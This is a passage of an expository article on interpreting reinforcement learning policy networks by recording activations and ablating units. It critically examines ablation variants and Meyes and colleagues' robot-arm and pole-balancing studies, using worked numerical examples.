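# Interpreting deep reinforcement learning policies by recording their activations and ablating parts of the network

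## Policy networks, activations and ablation

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to control something, such as a game character, a robot arm, or a cart with a pole hinged on top. Anyone with the trained network can read every number in it, but can't tell from the numbers alone why the agent pushes left at one moment and right at the next. Some researchers therefore study the network as neuroscientists study a brain. They record the activity of its artificial neurons while the agent acts, relate that activity to the actions, then disable some of the neurons and see what changes. These experiments are far easier to run on a network than on an animal, but interpreting the results takes care, because disabling a neuron can make the agent fail for reasons that have little to do with what the neuron did.

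### The agent and its network

At each time step, the agent receives an observation (such as the angle and speed of the pole), takes an action (such as a push on the cart) and receives a reward, a number that the designers set to be high when things go well. An episode is one run from the start to success, failure or the time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and training adjusts the agent to increase it.

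Many agents for control tasks consist of two networks. The actor, or policy network, maps the observation to an action. The critic estimates the return that will follow from an action in a given situation, and training adjusts the actor's weights to raise that estimate. The critic isn't used to choose actions after training, so the actor is the network to examine. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) studied actors of this kind that balance poles and pendulums. These actors had 400 units (artificial neurons) in the first hidden layer and 300 in the second.

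Researchers usually judge an agent by its return, but Meyes and colleagues argue that this gives no reason to trust the agent. Different rules can produce the same actions in every situation that came up in training. In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball by a fixed rule, so an agent can locate the ball nearly as well from the paddle as from the ball itself. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), trained agents rely on the opponent's paddle, "selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons". Researchers can't detect this from the score until someone changes how the opponent moves.

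This example shows the arithmetic in a policy network much smaller than any in use. The pole leans 0.2 radians to the right and is swinging back to the left at 0.5 radians per second, so the observation is (0.2, −0.5). The first hidden layer has three units. Each multiplies the two numbers by its own weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units in real networks also add a constant, the bias, which is zero here.

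- The first unit has weights 3 and 1, so it gets 0.6 − 0.5 and outputs 0.1.
- The second has weights −3 and −1, gets −0.1 and outputs 0.
- The third has weights 0 and −2. It responds only to leftward swing, and outputs 1.0.

The second hidden layer receives 0.1 and 1.0. One unit outputs (2 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 1.0) = 0.7, and the other outputs (−1 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 1.0) = 0.3. The action is the first output minus twice the second, or 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is a weak push to the right. A weak push is sensible because the pole is already on its way back.

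### Activation space, correlation and maps

A unit's activation is the number it outputs at a time step. The first layer's three activations, (0.1, 0, 1.0), are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. Over the episode, this point traces a path. For a layer of 300 units, the path runs through 300 dimensions. The recording is a table with one row per time step and one column per unit.

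The simplest thing to do with a column is to compare it with the actions. If $a_t$ is the unit's activation at step $t$, $u_t$ the action, and $\bar a$ and $\bar u$ their averages over the episode, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(u_t-\bar u)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t-\bar u)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation between a unit's activation and the agent's action runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the unit is most active when the agent pushes hardest to the right. The correlation pattern is the list of these values for all units. Pearson's formula measures only straight-line relations, so a unit that responds to hard pushes in either direction can score zero. It also ignores scale, so a unit whose activation barely changes can score 1. If a unit stays inactive throughout, the denominator is zero and the correlation is undefined.

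Researchers can't visualize a path in 300 dimensions directly, so they reduce it to an embedding, a map in two or three dimensions, which always loses some information. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points spread out most and projects the points onto the first two or three. This preserves the large-scale layout only as far as those directions capture it. Two states that differ only along the other directions appear at the same point, though the difference may still affect the action if the later weights are large.

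t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to keep each point's near neighbours near. It does that well, at the price of nearly everything else: the distance between two clusters on the map means little, and so does the size of a cluster. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting graph. It too favours neighbourhoods. It often keeps more of the overall arrangement, though much of that depends on the starting positions, and distances between clusters remain a poor guide.

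A UMAP map has no fixed position, scale or orientation. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) mapped successive layers of image classifiers. To make the maps comparable, they gave each one the same starting coordinates, then shifted, scaled and rotated it to fit the one before. Without a step like this, a visible difference between the maps of a healthy and a damaged network may be due only to how UMAP happened to arrange the points.

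### Ablation and its variants

Ablating a unit means disabling it in a trained network, without retraining, and comparing the result with the undamaged baseline agent. Suppose the experimenter holds the unit for leftward swing in the small network above at zero. The second layer now outputs 0.2 and 0, and the action becomes 0.2. The agent pushes twice as hard as the baseline because it has lost part of the evidence that the pole is coming back.

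An experimenter can also replace a unit's activation with a value other than zero. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation, and resample ablation uses its activation from another, randomly chosen situation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add a fourth variant, which searches for the constant that harms performance least. They explain that the choice of value matters because replacing an activation can have two effects. It deletes the information the activation carried, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, but it can also "spoof" the rest of the network by inserting a value that stands for some other situation or for no situation at all.

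A single ReLU unit shows the problem with zero ablation. Suppose its activation stays between 5 and 7 in every episode. A ReLU unit in the next layer doubles this activation, subtracts 10 and adds between 0 and 3 from other sources, so its input normally lies between 0 and 7. Clamping the first unit to zero drops that input to between −10 and −7, so the second unit outputs zero in every situation. Later layers then receive a state that never occurred in training. The damage would be much the same if the first unit's activation had always been 6 and carried no information. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) formally splits an activation into an average and a deviation that depends on the input, and shows that zero ablation removes both while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

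Replacing a unit's activation with its mean is not always safer than replacing it with zero. Many ReLU units output 0 most of the time. If a unit outputs 0 in nine steps out of ten and 10 in the tenth, its mean is 1, a value it never takes, while 0 is its usual output. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a proposal for testing explanations of networks, objects to both zero and mean ablation because they can give units values they never take. It prefers resampling, which at least uses values that occur.

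Activation values that each occur naturally may never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with two units whose natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of a state at the disc's right edge with the second coordinate of a state at its top edge gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes. In a pole-balancing agent, one unit would encode a pole that hangs down while its neighbours encode one that stands upright. Grant and colleagues call such a state harmless if the later layers are insensitive to the difference, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the network never uses without intervention. How often pernicious states arise seems to vary by model. *Right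 Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) found that successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of language models, relied on such unnatural activity in almost no cases. In the newer Qwen2.5-7B, it found signs of this reliance in about 30% of one method's successes on one task.

Recent comparisons of the variants also come from language models, so they show how much the choice can matter, but not how much it does in a policy network. In language models, it often matters little. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for large components and at 0.80 to 0.86 for sets of single neurons. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five selected components of Llama-3.1-8B cut its score on school maths problems by about 41% with zeros and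 36% with means, compared with 6% for five random components. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found the same overall pattern with each variant they tried, though the effect sizes differed a good deal.

In other comparisons, the results depended more on the replacement value. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), zero and mean ablation agreed almost perfectly in models whose average activations are close to zero. They agreed much less well (a correlation of 0.54) in GPT-2, whose averages often are not close to zero, as the example of the unit that never falls below 5 would suggest. The same could happen in policy networks, because a ReLU unit cannot go negative, so any unit that is ever active has an average above zero. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* describes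 a set of components that passed its test under mean ablation and scored zero under resampling. Li and Janson found that for the median component of GPT-2-small on one task, replacement with the best constant did only 11% of the harm that replacement with zero did. They attribute the rest of the harm from zero ablation to spoofing.

There is no agreed remedy. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tried mean ablation, found its effects less consistent across models, and returned to zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* also uses zero ablation, but treats a large effect "only as evidence of necessity under complete removal", which seems the right reading for any study that used only zero ablation.

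### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A language model in these experiments answers a fixed list of questions, whereas an agent's actions change what it observes next, so the experimenter can test an agent in two ways.

In an open-loop test, the altered network receives a fixed set of recorded observations, and the experimenter compares its actions with those of the baseline agent. The change from 0.1 to 0.2 in the small network is an open-loop result, because the observation stayed the same when one unit was removed. In a closed-loop test, the altered network's actions control the cart. The doubled push moves the cart too far and the pole swings the other way, so from the second step on, the altered and baseline agents receive different observations.

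Only the closed-loop test shows whether the agent can still do its task. The network may correct an error when the next observation shows the pole off-centre, or small errors may accumulate until the pole falls. The size of the open-loop change does not show which will happen. But activations recorded in closed loop are hard to interpret. If the surviving units behave differently after an ablation, the cause may be the input they have lost. It may also be that the pole is now hanging down instead of upright, and the same units in the intact network would behave the same way in that position. Replaying recorded observations distinguishes between these explanations.

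### Carrying information, being necessary, being sufficient

A unit carries information about the pole's speed if its activation allows a better-than-chance guess at the speed. It is necessary for a task if the agent fails without it. Li and Subramani define a set of components as sufficient if the set alone reproduces the behaviour. One unit out of several hundred is very unlikely to meet that definition. A weaker test is to force the unit to a chosen value and check whether the agent behaves as one would predict from that value.

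A unit can carry information that the agent doesn't need. If two units both track the pole's speed, the agent may keep working after losing either one. *Causal scrubbing* gives a more misleading example, a network with a backup part that takes over only when the main part is inactive. Zeroing the main part then looks harmless, even though the intact network depended on it. A unit can also be necessary without carrying any information about the pole. The network fails without the unit stuck at 6, whose activation never changes.

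A claim of necessity also needs a control, since removing any large group of units will do some harm. Li and Subramani draw a random group of the same size and the same mix of component types from the rest of the network, and define necessity as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random group}-\text{accuracy without the chosen group}}{\text{accuracy of the intact network}}$$

Even a group of components that passes the test may be necessary for every task. With one of the two methods for choosing components, removing the large components that matter for a task reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those chosen for other tasks. For groups of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. If a lesion stops an agent from balancing a pole, we therefore learn little about balancing unless the agent keeps some other ability.

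### From brain lesions to network ablation

The reasoning is much older than neural networks. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and observed what the animals could no longer do. In 1861 Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost almost all speech and found damage in the left frontal lobe. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons to study vision, and Meyes and colleagues name that work as a model for their own.

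Richard Meyes came to the subject from neuroscience, after two years of research on the visual cortex at Jülich, according to an interview with the Institute for Technologies and Management of Digital Transformation in Wuppertal. Meyes overstates the novelty of the resulting thesis when he says in the interview that it applied such ablations to artificial neurons for the first time. The thesis's first paper cites earlier work that ablated units responding to a single class of image, and engineers had long removed units to make networks smaller, a practice called pruning.

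*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) is still a good introduction to what ablation can reveal. It mainly studies a small classifier of handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU units and an accuracy of 94.6%. The experimenters silenced the units of the first layer one at a time. Silencing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and nearly eliminated recognition of 1, 4, 7 and 9. Silencing unit 19 lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because of errors on the digit 1, and silencing unit 6 lowered it by 1.4. Silencing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7 points.

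These ablations set a unit's output to zero, so the 44.5 points may partly reflect the removal of unit 12's average activation as well as the loss of any information it carried. Removing some pairs of units together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects, which Meyes and colleagues take as a sign of redundancy. That is plausible, but the same effect could occur with two units that respond to quite different features, if the network recognises a digit by such a slim margin that it can lose either unit but not both. They also plotted the misread digits on a t-SNE map and inferred that units represent both local and global structure in the data, but the map can support only the inference about local structure.

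The follow-up on image classifiers, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared how strongly a unit responds, how selectively it responds and how much ablating it reduces performance. Meyes and colleagues concluded that none of these measures alone establishes a unit's importance, which leaves it rather unclear what would make a unit important.

In the 2019 study, Meyes and colleagues also retrained VGG-19, a large image classifier, after removing a quarter of the filters (groups of units that share weights) from one layer. After one more pass through the training data, the network's accuracy was within one percentage point of the original. Even after they removed about 80% of a layer's filters, retraining restored accuracy to within four points of the original.

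In most machine-learning papers, an "ablation study" does not involve removing parts of a trained network. The researchers leave out a design choice, such as a normalisation step or a term in the reward, train a new system without it and compare the scores. This shows whether the choice helps learning, but not what a trained network relies on, because a network can learn to manage without a part that it would otherwise rely on, as VGG-19 did in one pass of training.

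## A robot arm that guides a loop along a wire

Shortly before the study of digit classifiers, members of the same group tried ablation on a policy network that controlled a real robot. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) examined whether the network, like a brain, does different jobs in different places and keeps working after losing a part. It concluded that the network does both. The conclusion that the network keeps working after damage is plausible, though the training method accounts for much of this robustness. The conclusion that different places do different jobs doesn't hold up, mainly because a unit's position has no meaning in the layer they ablated.

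### The task and the network

The robot has to move a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. *Modular Transfer Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Robotics*, Bitter's dissertation from the same group, describes the setup. A UR5 industrial arm holds the loop, and the wire is 150 cm long and 1 cm thick. The loop and wire are part of an electrical circuit, so any contact changes the voltage. A camera on the tool films the stretch of wire just ahead, and the agent receives the image scaled down to 40 by 40 pixels. At each step it outputs three numbers: how far to move forward (up to 3 cm), how far to move sideways (up to 3 cm either way) and how far to turn (up to 90° either way). On a simple S-shaped wire, a closely related agent learned the task in 23 minutes, over about 700 episodes.

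The training method was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced it as an actor-critic method for continuous actions, such as distances and angles. The actor begins with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image and record where each filter's pattern occurs. Two fully connected layers follow, with 400 and 200 units, and each of their units receives input from the whole previous layer. The 200 units feed three outputs, one for each part of the action. During training, dropout silenced each of the actor's units at random with a probability of 0.2.

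The agents could finish a wire, but they moved erratically. On a straight stretch they rarely went straight ahead, even though the reward penalised motion without progress.

### Ten groups and six types

Lillian and colleagues trained the actor from scratch five times, on different wire paths, each time until it could complete a wire. They divided the last hidden layer into ten groups of about 20 neighbouring units and disabled one group at a time by setting its weights and biases to zero. The test was open-loop, so each ablated network received the same 24 images, eight from each of three categories of wire shape.

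The forward motion hardly varied from image to image, so Lillian and colleagues left it out. They described each ablated network by a sideways movement and a rotation for each image, which makes 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 numbers. With ten groups in each of five networks, there were 50 such descriptions, each a point in a 48-dimensional space. After normalising the data from each training, they clustered the points with K-means, which places a chosen number of centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps.

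The experimenter has to choose the number of clusters. Lillian and colleagues tried every number from 2 to 12 and compared the silhouette scores. For a single point, the silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ is the average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. Scores run from −1 to 1. Six clusters gave the best average, 0.309, well clear of the rest. It is still a low score. At 0.309, a point's own cluster is about 70% as far away as the next one, so the types shade into one another.

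Lillian and colleagues inferred that the units serve six loosely defined roles. Three of these roles appeared in all five training runs, and the other three each appeared in four. For two of the roles, removing a group of units that served that role pushed the action strongly to the right, so they inferred that these groups normally help move the loop left. They concluded that the network shows "clear localization of function", as the human brain does, and that it resists damage, because removing one group never eliminated the ability to produce a given movement.

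### Neighbours in a fully connected layer

Different patches of the brain's motor cortex control different parts of the body. *TopoNets* (2025) describes this kind of layout, in which nearby cells do similar things, as a core feature of brains that most artificial networks lack. To get it, engineers have to add a term to the training objective or rearrange the units after training.

Lillian and colleagues anticipated this objection. They conceded that neighbouring units may have nothing in common in a network whose inputs come in an arbitrary order, but argued that convolutions preserve the layout of an image, so neighbours should represent similar information. This is true of the convolutional layers but not of the layer they ablated, because every unit in the fully connected layer before it already combines information from the whole image.

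A tiny network illustrates the problem. Its two inputs are the amounts of wire in the left and right halves of the image, so a left bend gives (2, 1) and a right bend gives (1, 2). Four ReLU units feed one output, and a positive output moves the loop left.

| Unit | Weights from the inputs | Activation, left bend | Activation, right bend | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
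| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.3 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 |
| D | 0, 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.1 |

The output is 0.4 for the left bend and −0.4 for the right bend. Suppose an experimenter divides the layer into two groups of neighbours, A with B and C with D, and removes one group at a time. Removing A and B shrinks the outputs to 0.1 and −0.1, and removing C and D shrinks them to 0.3 and −0.3. The experimenter would conclude that both groups help to steer in both directions.

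Swapping B and C, together with all their weights, leaves the network's behaviour exactly as before, because the output adds up the same four products in a different order. But the groups of neighbours are now A with C and B with D. Without A and C the outputs are −0.5 and −1.0, and without B and D they are 0.9 and 0.6, so the experimenter now finds one group for moving left and another for moving right.

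*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formula for this symmetry, which holds for a hidden layer of any width. Ordinary training has no way to sort the units into an order. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018) shows that if the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, and the training rule treats all units alike, every ordering of the hidden units remains equally likely after training. According to *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026), the common optimiser Adam treats units alike if its settings and starting state don't favour any of them. A block of 20 neighbours in the robot's actor is therefore a random draw of 20 units from the layer.

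### A steady shift from arithmetic alone

In every training, removing a group shifted the output in one direction whatever the image, and only a few groups shifted it by much. This looks like a set of roles until one writes down what the layer does. It sits directly before the outputs, so each output is

$$u = g\Big(c + \sum_j w_j h_j\Big)$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_j$ its weight to the output, $c$ a constant, and $g$ an increasing function that keeps the result in range. Silencing a group $G$ subtracts $\sum_{j \in G} w_j h_j$ from the sum in brackets. Because ReLU activations are never negative, removing a unit with a positive weight can only lower the output, and removing one with a negative weight can only raise it, for every possible image.

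Within a group, positive and negative terms can cancel, as they did for A and B, so a consistent direction isn't guaranteed. But it is likely. With each activation split into its average $\bar h_j$ and its deviation from that average, the subtracted sum becomes

$$\sum_{j \in G} w_j h_j = \sum_{j \in G} w_j \bar h_j + \sum_{j \in G} w_j (h_j - \bar h_j)$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every image. It outweighs the second sum, so the output always moves the same way, unless the weights balance or the activations vary widely around their averages. In most random groups the positive and negative weights will roughly balance, but a few groups will be unbalanced by chance, which would also explain why only a few ablations had a large effect. Mean ablation would have avoided the constant shift.

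The steady shift also fits badly with Lillian and colleagues' test. They reasoned that if a region helps to turn the robot left, removing it should change the actions for images of left-turning wires. The shift looks more like a constant added to every action, although its size may have varied between images.

The six types recur across trainings, but this is weak evidence that separate trainings produce matching parts. If the shift barely depends on the image, the 48 numbers reduce to roughly two, one for sideways movement and one for rotation. The ten random groups from each training would then scatter over a plane, and K-means would divide them into six regions even if they formed no natural clusters. If each group is equally likely to land in any of the six, the chance that a given region receives none of a training's ten groups is $(5/6)^{10}$, or about 0.16, so each type should appear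 in about 4.2 of the five trainings by luck. The average in the experiment was 4.5, though clusters of unequal size would lower the expected 4.2 somewhat.

### The missing control

Silencing random groups of units would distinguish between the explanations. For each trained network, the experimenter would draw many random sets of 20 units from the same layer, silence each set, and cluster the results in the same way. If random sets fall into recurring types as readily as sets of neighbouring units do, the types have nothing to do with regions of the network. The test needs no robot time, only more passes of the same 24 images through the networks. Given how training treats the order of units, it would be very surprising if neighbouring sets gave different results from random ones.

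Such a control can change how researchers interpret a result. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) disturbed units in AI models to imitate the naming errors of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Disturbing random sets of units reproduced the patients' overall pattern as well as disturbing specially selected sets of the same size, so the match didn't depend on which units were disturbed. The study compared the models with the patients as a group, not with each patient.

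Specialised groups of units may still exist, but an experimenter has to find them by something other than position. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped the units of image classifiers by the strength of their connections or by how closely their activity correlated. They compared the effect of removing each group with the effect of removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. More of their groups were unusually important than chance would predict, though the groups weren't always more important than random ones on average. In their 2019 work on VGG-19, Meyes and colleagues also ignored position and ablated filters with similar weights together.

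Lillian and colleagues acknowledge that their division into groups might be arbitrary and that they can identify only a group's average function, since neighbouring units may not all do the same thing. They call for ablations at other scales and for larger datasets; theirs were small because the model had to learn in real time on a robot. They present the work as a first step, but "clear localization of function" is a much stronger claim than these limits justify.

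### Resistance to damage

Lillian and colleagues compare the network's resilience with that of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who lived for years after an iron rod passed through his left frontal lobe. Unlike Gage, however, the actor had been trained with some of its units silenced. A dropout rate of 0.2 silenced about 40 of the 200 units at a time during training, whereas each ablation silenced about 20. Because neighbouring units are in effect a random sample, each ablation resembled a milder form of dropout.

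Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested this effect directly in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). They trained digit classifiers with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then removed more and more units. The classifiers lost very little training accuracy until the fraction of units removed exceeded the dropout rate. Bitter reports that every attempt to train the wire-loop robot's actor without dropout failed, so comparing actors trained with and without it would be difficult.

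It is also unclear how much damage the robot could take in practice, since Lillian and colleagues report no run in which an ablated actor controlled the arm. Suppose that the loop sits $x$ millimetres too far left, and that the intact agent corrects half of this error at each step. An ablation adds a steady 6 mm to the left, which is 0.2 on the output's scale from −1 to 1. The error then follows

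$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.5\,x_t + 6$$

The loop starts centred on the wire. Its offset grows to 6, 9 and 10.5 mm over the first three steps and levels off at 12 mm. The damaged agent completes the wire slightly off-centre if the loop has more than 12 mm of clearance, but with 10 mm the loop touches the wire at the third step.

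## Pole and pendulum agents: how much damage a policy survives

Meyes and colleagues tested their damaged agents in closed loop on simulated pole and pendulum tasks and measured how much of their return the agents kept. One agent could lose half of its first hidden layer without any drop in return, while another could fail after losing a twentieth. They inferred from how the damage differed between tasks that the first layer represents how to swing a pole up and the second how to control a cart. The measurements are useful evidence about robustness, but the inference about layers is weak, mainly because each task had its own network.

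### Three tasks and three networks

In cart-pole swing-up, a pole hangs from a cart on a rail, and the agent has to swing the pole up and keep it upright using only pushes on the cart. In cart-pole balance, the pole starts upright. In pendulum swing-up, the pendulum hangs from a fixed pivot instead of a cart, and the agent applies a turning force to it.

Meyes and colleagues trained one agent on each task for 800,000 time steps with DDPG, the method also used for the robot arm. Each actor had two hidden layers of ReLU units with layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a layer's values at every step to keep their average and spread fixed. The intact agents had returns of 886.4 in cart-pole swing-up, 1000 in cart-pole balance and −275.87 in pendulum swing-up, where the agent receives only penalties.

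To compare the tasks, they rescaled each return $R$ as

$$\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\text{baseline}}-R_{\min}}$$

so that the lowest return in a task becomes 0 and the baseline agent's becomes 1. A damaged agent can score above 1 if the baseline left room for improvement, and the pendulum agent did. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, take −140 as the score that solves this task, based on public leaderboards. The balancing agent probably had no room at all. Tasks of this type usually pay one point for every step the pole stays up, and 1000 looks like the maximum. If so, a damaged agent that lets the pole wobble without dropping it still gets a perfect score.

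### Sliding a block of damage along a layer

To damage an actor, Meyes and colleagues clamped the activations of a block of neighbouring units to zero for an episode. They then moved the block along the layer by 10 units and ran the agent again. They used 13 block sizes, from 5% to 90% of the layer. For a layer of $N$ units, a block of $w$ units and a stride of $s$, the number of positions is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{N-w}{s}\right\rfloor+1$$

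where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Share of the layer | First layer (400 units) | Second layer (300 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 units, 39 positions | 15 units, 29 positions |
| 30% | 120 units, 29 positions | 90 units, 22 positions |
| 90% | 360 units, 5 positions | 270 units, 4 positions |

Some of the paper's counts don't match this formula. The paper reports 29 ablations for 5% of the first layer, where the formula gives 39, and 29 for 30% of the second layer, where the formula gives 22. It also describes the 30% block as 120 units in both layers, though 120 units would be 40% of the second. These may be errors in the text, or the experimenters may have run or plotted fewer positions than the stride implies. The discrepancies don't affect the broad pattern of results, but they leave the number of ablations behind some results unclear.

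The ablations also overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of separate ones would. The first layer has 29 blocks of 120 units, but successive blocks share 110 units, and only three blocks would fit without overlap. At 90%, the five blocks in the first layer have 320 units in common. The order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so each block is in effect a random sample of the layer, and ablating it is a reasonable way to measure robustness.

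### What the damage did

| Task | Damage to the first layer | Damage to the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Return falls slowly and steadily as blocks grow | Return falls sharply even with small blocks |
| Pendulum swing-up | Return falls slowly and steadily as blocks grow | Return barely changes up to a third of the layer |
| Cart-pole balance | Return generally unchanged up to half the layer | Return falls sharply even with small blocks |

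These are averages, and the effect varied a lot from block to block. Removing 30% of the first layer usually hurt the two swing-up agents, but some blocks made little difference and removing a few raised the return. In the second layer, removing any block of this size severely harmed the cart-pole swing-up agent, and all but two blocks did the same to the balancing agent. The pendulum agent was often unaffected or improved. The location of small blocks mattered too. In the first layer of the cart-pole swing-up agent, removing almost any block of 20 units did little harm, but removing either of two particular blocks made the agent fail.

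### Why an ablation might do nothing, or help

Meyes and colleagues suggest that some ablations may have been harmless because the network has spare units that contribute nothing, or because several units carry the same information. They suggest that other ablations raised the return because some units compete, and removing one side ends the competition. They didn't test these explanations, but later work provides some evidence about each.

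Spare capacity is common in reinforcement learning. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) divided each unit's average absolute activation by the average for its layer, and called the unit dormant if this score was at or below a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the number of dormant units grew during training in both the actors and the critics of agents that control simulated bodies. Sokar and colleagues removed these units every 200,000 steps, and the agents performed as well as before. A unit that always outputs zero can't affect the action, so this result shows that the units would not have become useful later.

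The pole agents probably had dormant units too, but these can't explain why the balancing agent still works after losing half a layer. If 300 of its 400 units were dormant, ablating a block of 200 would still remove about 50 of the 100 working units, because those are scattered through the layer. The agent must be able to balance with roughly half of its working units, however many it has.

Redundancy is harder to detect, since removing one of two interchangeable units has no effect. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a very small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders better than chance. They silenced its units one at a time, which mostly made little difference, and then in many combinations. They used the combinations to calculate each unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. The calculation removes units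 one by one in a random order, records how much the score drops when a given unit is removed, and averages that drop over many orders. If either of two units is enough to earn the full score, the score drops to zero only when the second of them is removed. Each unit is second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of half the score. In the Space Invaders network, the unit with the highest Shapley value had hardly mattered when it was silenced alone.

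The same experiment casts doubt on the idea of competing units. Silencing either of two units on its own raised the network's score, but across all the combinations of silenced units, a different unit was the harmful one. A higher score after one ablation is therefore poor evidence of what the silenced units were doing.

A higher score after ablation may not be evidence that the agent improved. Meyes and colleagues describe recording an episode for each ablation and report no averages over repeated episodes. Oller and colleagues found that a pendulum controller's score can vary widely with the starting position, at least for controllers that aren't reliably good. If starting positions varied in the ablation runs, some of the many damaged agents would have beaten a mediocre baseline of −275.87 by luck. Running the intact agent many times from the same starting positions would show how large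 a gain can come from luck alone.

More damage doesn't always lower the score, even when chance is ruled out. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, removed connections from an agent that drives a simulated taxi and used a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an outcome over all possible episodes. Removing about 42% of the first layer slightly raised the probability that the taxi completes two jobs. The intact agent always completed two jobs, so the rise was presumably a partial recovery from the effects of lighter pruning.

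### What other controllers can lose

Engineers who prune policies to make them smaller have measured how much damage policies tolerate on a wider range of tasks. Their results suggest that the amount depends heavily on the task and on the method used to choose what to remove.

In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) gradually removed connections while agents were learning to move simulated bodies. Averaged over five training runs, HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, kept its return until about 70% of the connections were gone, while the one-legged Hopper began to deteriorate at about 40%. Pedley and colleagues attribute HalfCheetah's tolerance to its smoother motion. Unlike the pole agents, these agents could adjust to each removal as they trained.

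Pruning during training can improve performance. In *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), pruning only the actor raised the success rate on a set of simulated robot tasks from 73% to 81%. The pruned actor also had fewer dormant units. The gain seems to come from better learning, so it isn't evidence that units in a finished network compete.

*Towards Efficient Robotic Manipulation Models with Self-Recursive Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to ablation, because it pruned finished robot policies without retraining them. When connections were removed at random from the main set of policies, success fell almost to zero beyond 20%. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing connections by their size, their typical input and their influence on errors in the action. They removed half of the eligible connections this way from OpenVLA,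 a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, and it still succeeded in 84% of trials, over 90% of the intact model's rate. Success also sometimes rose as pruning increased, which they attribute to small changes in action that alter the rest of an episode. The same effect could explain some of the pole agents' gains without assuming that units compete.

The balancing agent tolerates random damage to its first layer much better than these robot policies tolerate damage. The comparison is loose, because Chen and colleagues removed single connections from many layers, while Meyes and colleagues removed whole units from one layer.

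Mallik and Ching, in *Episodically adapted network-based controllers*, give the clearest example of how much the damage a network tolerates depends on its task. They used the same design of small network for two tasks, silenced some of its units during learning and let the rest continue adapting. The network that steered a point to a target tolerated the loss of 80% of its units, compared with 20% for the network that balanced a pendulum on a cart. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the tasks, and note that their method relies on an approximation that breaks down once the pendulum tips too far.

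### From tasks to layers

Meyes and colleagues went further than measuring tolerance. Their argument about what each layer represents has three premises.

1. Damage to the first layer lowers the return in the two tasks that require a swing-up, and hardly affects the task that doesn't.
2. Damage to the second layer sharply lowers the return in the two tasks that have a cart, and hardly affects the task without one.
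3. If damage to a layer impairs only the tasks that share some component, the layer represents that component.

They conclude that the first layer represents the swing-up and the second the control of the cart.

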